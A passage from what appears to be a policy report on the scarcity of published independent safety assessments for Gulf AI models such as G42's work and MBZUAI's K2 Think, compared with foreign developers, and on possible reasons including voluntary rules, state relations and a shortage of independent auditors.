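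A foreign developer's system card is a useful starting point, but before relying on it, the buyer should check whether it covers the same version of the model, the language customers will use and the safeguards that will be switched on. A card based on English conversations is weak evidence about a service that answers in Gulf Arabic. G42 acknowledges that safety tools are hard to apply across languages and cultures.

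The card may also contain little outside testing. Suppose a Saudi bank is considering Grok, a model from the American company xAI. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found that it had dropped this commitment by August. The bank would have to look for outside tests of the version on offer, and then arrange its own tests of the Arabic service it built.

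### How the result compares with other regions

AI systems from outside the Gulf also often lack published independent assessments. The AI Agent Index found no public information on third-party testing for 23 of 30 prominent agents, none of them from a Gulf company. By this measure, K2 Think is not unusual. The fairest comparison, however, is with other models, using the same definition of a published assessment.

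G42 scored higher than Anthropic for its promises about outside auditors, but by October 2025 it had no outside review to show. METR has published a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison is a good reason to judge developers by the reports they can produce.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a closer match for K2 Think because its developer also planned to release the weights. The model came out on 16 July 2026, with the weights due by 27 July. The British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI examined its hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They described the weights as not yet released, so they seem to have finished before anyone could download the model, though people were already using it. They evaluated one risk and did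 not do a full audit, but people deciding whether to download Kimi K3 had findings from somebody other than its developer. The search found nothing similar for K2 Think.

Priorities may explain part of the difference. Government institutes have good reason to test the most capable models first, and MBZUAI compares K2 Think with small and medium-sized open models. A weaker model can still do harm, particularly in a hospital, but an institute concerned with cyberattacks and biological weapons is less likely to test it.

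### Why there may be no outside report

The simplest explanation for the lack of published assessments is that nobody had to publish them. The UAE's ethics guidelines aren't binding and G42's framework is voluntary, so a company that skips an audit risks only some embarrassment. But that can't be the whole explanation, because American developers published some outside tests before any law required it. Customers, journalists, former employees and competitors were asking them for evidence, and Gulf developers may face less of that pressure.

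MBZUAI releases the material behind K2 Think that companies usually protect, so commercial secrecy explains very little in that case. Secrecy might explain why G42 withholds its internal capability reports, but not why it withholds an auditor's name.

The developers' relations with the state could matter more. In its framework, G42 promises the UAE government "more detailed information" than it gives to other companies. Officials may therefore have seen test results that the public has not, and may feel no need for a published report. Sharing results only with officials would be reasonable for details that could help someone build a weapon, but it doesn't help a hospital in another country that has downloaded the model. The Falcon models would be a better test of whether state ownership discourages publication, because the institute that builds them belongs to a government council.

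The shortage of auditors is an obstacle, and G42 has made it slightly worse for itself. METR and SaferAI are among the few organisations that know this work well, and both helped write G42's framework. If either audited G42's compliance, it would be judging rules it had helped design. It could still check fairly whether G42 ran a test on time, but it would find it awkward to report that the rules were too vague. G42 would do better to hire a firm that had no part in the framework.

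A local body might eventually fill the gap. G42, Microsoft and MBZUAI have set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi, which they say is independent of its founders. It could train auditors and fund research on Arabic tests. But it would be a poor choice to audit K2 Think, because two of the foundation's three founders built the model. G42 also runs a programme that trains Emiratis in red-teaming, among other skills. The programme's 130 annotators work on G42's projects for now, but some of them could later test models for a regulator or an independent firm.

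Limited scrutiny by journalists and campaign groups could plausibly explain a lack of published assessments for systems that only local people can observe. It is a less likely explanation for open models such as K2 Think, which someone in another country can download, test and write about. Nobody abroad can test the cameras in Riyadh's parks, and a resident who wants to may have no access to the software and good reason to be careful.

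The search may also have missed some reports. Organisations sometimes publish a report as an attachment that search engines index badly, leave the product's name out of the title, or take the report down after a year. MBZUAI and G42 could easily settle the question by listing every outside assessment of their models on one page, including those they can't publish, with the assessor's name and the dates of the work.
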